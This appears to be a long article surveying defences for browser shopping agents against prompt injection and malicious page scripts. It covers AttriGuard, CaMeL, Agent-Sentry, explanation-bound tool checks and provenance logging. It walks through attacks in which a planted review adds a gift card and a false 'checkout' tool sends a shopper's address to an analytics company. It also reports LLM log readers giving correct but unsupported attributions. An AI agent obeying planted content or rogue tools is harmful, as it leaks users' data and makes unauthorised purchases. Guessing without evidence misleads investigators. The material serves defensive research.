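AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones. The difference could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from 36 percentage points fewer blocks of unauthorised actions to 15 points more. The language model was stricter with the unauthorised actions it evaluated, but more than half of the unauthorised actions never reached it because the rerun had produced the identical call. Ahad and colleagues don't establish why the reruns matched so often.

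The cases were designed to be difficult for AttriGuard, and Ahad and colleagues report that it allowed every harmless run they tested, so a user shouldn't expect it to block almost half of all ordinary calls.

Their live test was also more favourable. They ran agents on 14 tasks, five times each, with outside text that conflicted with the user's request. The unauthorised result occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and in 2 of 70 with it. The agent achieved what the user had authorised in 38 runs without AttriGuard and 47 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

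The agent went on to do what the user wanted in 12 of the 13 cases where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised call, but in none of the 9 cases where it blocked an authorised one. In the version that Ahad and colleagues tested, a block could also make AttriGuard skip its next check, which let 18 of 168 sensitive calls run unchecked. They don't claim that other versions have this fault.

AttriGuard appears to prevent real harm, but the rerun measures influence and can't show who had the right to decide. Its result is useful evidence, but an audit log that recorded "survived the rerun" as "authorised by the user" would misstate what the rerun showed.

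### Do models act on a source's authority?

A simpler approach would be to tell the model where each statement came from and let it decide how much weight to give each one. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (July 2026) reports a direct test of this on 450 constructed tasks, using several families of open-weight models. The test changed only the authority of the statement's source and kept the task, the statement, its position and the rules the same.

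Changing the source's authority changed the agent's action in 5.4% of cases where the statement competed with the evidence the agent was supposed to use, and in 1.7% of cases where it supported that evidence. The models therefore responded to the source more often when it mattered, but in the great majority of cases they acted the same way whether or not the source was trusted.

The low rates alone don't show that models usually obey untrusted statements, because a model that ignored a misleading statement from both sources would also show no change. A second test weakened the valid evidence. In 2.4% of comparisons, the agent apparently chose correctly with full evidence, made an error when an unauthorised statement competed with weaker evidence, and chose correctly again without that statement.

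The tasks were constructed, so these percentages don't estimate how often such errors happen in use. They do suggest that a label in the prompt isn't enough and that software outside the model has to enforce it. Similarly, Phalanx's trust labels barely affected attacks until a second agent acted on them.

### When the label names the wrong owner

CaMeL enforces its labels strictly, so it is a good example of what can happen when a label is wrong. As Sequeira and colleagues describe it, one model plans the task from the user's request alone, including how data should pass between tools. A separate executor can call tools only as the plan specifies, and further checks control which data each tool may receive. A planted review can't add a gift card to the plan, because the planning model never reads the review.

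Suppose the shopper asks to have the shoes sent to the address in the shop account, and the analytics script has already registered the only `checkout` tool. The planning model chooses that tool. A rule allows the address to go only to the shop, and the browser has labelled the tool as the shop's, so the rule permits the call. CaMeL then carries out the plan exactly and sends the address to the analytics company. If the label had been correct, the rule would have blocked the call.

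The planning model also needs descriptions of the available tools. Researchers write these descriptions in a benchmark, but on a web page the analytics script supplies its own, so the planning model might include `verify_address` in the plan. Keeping reviews away from the planning model wouldn't prevent this if the system treated tool descriptions as trustworthy.

The same false `checkout` would look safe in Agent-Sentry's graph. The item came from the shopper's prompt and the address from the shop's account page, so both have depth 0 if the account page counts as trusted. The graph would miss the error because it traces where the arguments came from, not who receives them.

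A wrong label would also hide that a false tool's output is untrusted. Suppose `verify_address` returns a new delivery address. When the agent passes that address to `checkout`, it has depth 1 if the system correctly classes the tool as untrusted, but depth 0 if the system mistakes the tool for the shop's and trusts it. If the system classes `verify_address` as a tool that only reads data, perhaps because of its read-only hint, Agent-Sentry won't examine the call to it.

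Sequeira and colleagues classified a fixed set of tools before their tests, so their main results don't show what happens when a tool is misclassified. A browser agent can't classify all its tools in advance, because each page may offer new ones.

AttriGuard depends less on labels because it rewrites the output of every tool, whoever owns it. It would treat an instruction from a false tool like one from any other tool. But it doesn't rewrite the tool list for the rerun, so the false `checkout` would be available in both runs, and the shopper's request would justify calling it in both. The misleading description of `verify_address` could also influence both runs, so the rerun might reproduce the bad call.

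All three designs would benefit from a reliable browser record of which script registered each tool, similar to the one GENTREE keeps for page elements. CaMeL and Agent-Sentry could use it to assign better labels. AttriGuard would need a separate rule about who may receive the shopper's data, because its rerun doesn't check ownership.

### What a log has to connect

Suppose the shopper finds a gift card on a bank statement and complains to the shop. The agent's chat history contains a request for shoes, the page has a recorded approval, and the shop's server has an order with a valid cookie. Each record may be accurate, yet an investigator still can't tell how the gift card got into the order. The log needs to connect five things to the same call:

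| Part of the log | What it should preserve | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | The exact words and the channel through which they arrived | Treating a forged user message as the shopper's |
| Tool owner | The script that registered the tool, a hash of its code and the page's origin | Treating the analytics company's `checkout` as the shop's |
| Arguments | Each value and the stored record that supplied it | Treating a reviewer's gift card as the shopper's choice |
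| Approval | What the prompt showed, who answered it and which call it covered | Treating the agent's click as the shopper's |
| Caller | The account, the agent and evidence such as a signature | Treating a script's request as the agent's |

A delegated token could supply part of the last row, but no single party can see everything in the table. The browser is best placed to identify the script, the agent's software has the request and the content the agent read, and the shop's server has the order. They would all need to store the same identifier for the call. The approval would also need to include the final arguments, because approving an order for shoes doesn't cover later changes to that order.

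Page scripts must not be able to write these records. If the shop kept the log in its own page, the analytics script could add a false approval or change the name of the tool's owner. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works related to recording what agents do and found little reporting of tamper-evident traces. A chain of hashes can expose later changes to the log, but it can't correct an owner that the browser recorded wrongly.

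Wang and colleagues also distinguish evidence that supports an action from content that only influenced it. The planted review influenced the gift card order but gave the agent no authority to place it. If a log used the same kind of arrow for both, an investigator would have to guess which one each arrow meant.

### Checking the agent's account against server records

A log may also contain the agent's explanation of a call. Models can give plausible explanations that leave out what influenced them, so an investigator can't treat an explanation as evidence of the cause. In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) reduce the explanation to specific claims that a server can check.

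Before a tool call runs, the agent states the call's purpose, the tool, the expected effect, the risk and any untrusted content involved. The server compares these claims with its own records of the user's request, its policies, its tools and the content. It refuses the call if a claim contradicts a hard fact, and sends uncertain or incomplete cases for review. The agent gains no new permissions when its claims match the records.

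For an amount of money, the check has two parts:

amount in the call ≤ amount the agent claims ≤ amount the user allowed

Suppose the shopper set a limit of £100, and the agent claims that an £85 order will cost at most £90. Both comparisons succeed because the order is below the claimed maximum, which is below the shopper's limit. If a review causes the agent to add a £25 gift card, the order rises to £110 and exceeds the claimed maximum. If the agent also raises its claim to £110, the claim exceeds the shopper's limit. A £5 gift card would pass both comparisons, so the server also needs a record that the shopper authorised only shoes. Producing that record from an ordinary request is as difficult here as it was for Hossen's gate.

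The system keeps the result of each check, reason codes, and digests of the records it used. An investigator can see which claim matched which fact without receiving the shopper's full conversation. But a digest of a review helps to identify the review only if somebody has kept the text.

The checker gave the specified answer in all 136 test scenarios that Zhu and Wang wrote, and it let through none of the 96 with serious contradictions. These results mainly confirm that the program follows its own rules. Agreement was much lower in an exploratory test where hosted language models generated the claims, at 71 of 96, 66 of 96 and 19 of 32. In a test based on AgentDojo, the existing controls had already prevented automatic approval of all 12 attacks, so the new check's contribution was to turn contradictions into outright refusals.

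The method assumes that the server's list of tools and its records of identity are correct. A shop could keep such a list for its own tools, separate from the one in the page. That still wouldn't stop the false `checkout`, because it sends the address to the analytics company without contacting the shop, so the shop's server would receive no claim to check.

### Correct answers without evidence

An investigator may ask a language model to read the log. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model doing this draws only conclusions that the evidence supports, using 64 cases from saved AgentDojo banking runs. They had asked the agents in those runs to list the identifiers of the inputs behind each action, but not every agent did.

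In one case, an agent read a bill, paid the account number in it, and gave `in-3` as the basis for the payment. The log showed that the account number appeared in the bill, but the readers also had to say which record the agent had cited. That requires a table linking `in-3` to a stored record. Without the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly guessed that the agent had cited the bill.

Yun and colleagues call a finding supported only if the supplied records establish it. In notation close to theirs, the correct set of cited sources is

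J = H ∩ m(B)

H is the set of earlier records that contain the value, B is the set of identifiers the agent cited, and m is the table that maps identifiers to records. If the answer depends on m and m is missing, the right response is to say that the evidence is insufficient.

The answer depended on the table in 28 of the 64 cases. Sonnet and a second reader, GPT-5.6 Luna, did as follows on those cases:

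| Reader | Table supplied? | Answers the evidence justified | Unsupported answers | Unsupported answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 21 | 5 | 0 |

Without the table, the only justified answer was to decline to name a source. Sonnet had found every earlier occurrence of the value in all 64 cases, so its problem wasn't poor searching. A test that scored only whether answers were correct would have given it credit for 22 guesses.

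Asking a second model for confirmation wouldn't solve this. Across the 64 cases, both readers gave the same correct but unsupported answer 11 times. An ordinary program that matched text and looked up identifiers gave the justified answer in every case, with or without the table. For this narrow question, an investigator would do better to run the program and use the language model for work that needs interpretation.

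The study covers one simulated banking environment, and Yun and colleagues removed the tables deliberately, so it doesn't estimate how often real logs lack them. A citation also doesn't show why the agent acted, since the agent may have cited the bill but followed an instruction from somewhere else.

Even a complete table can't supply the analytics company's name if the browser recorded only the shop's origin for the false `checkout`.
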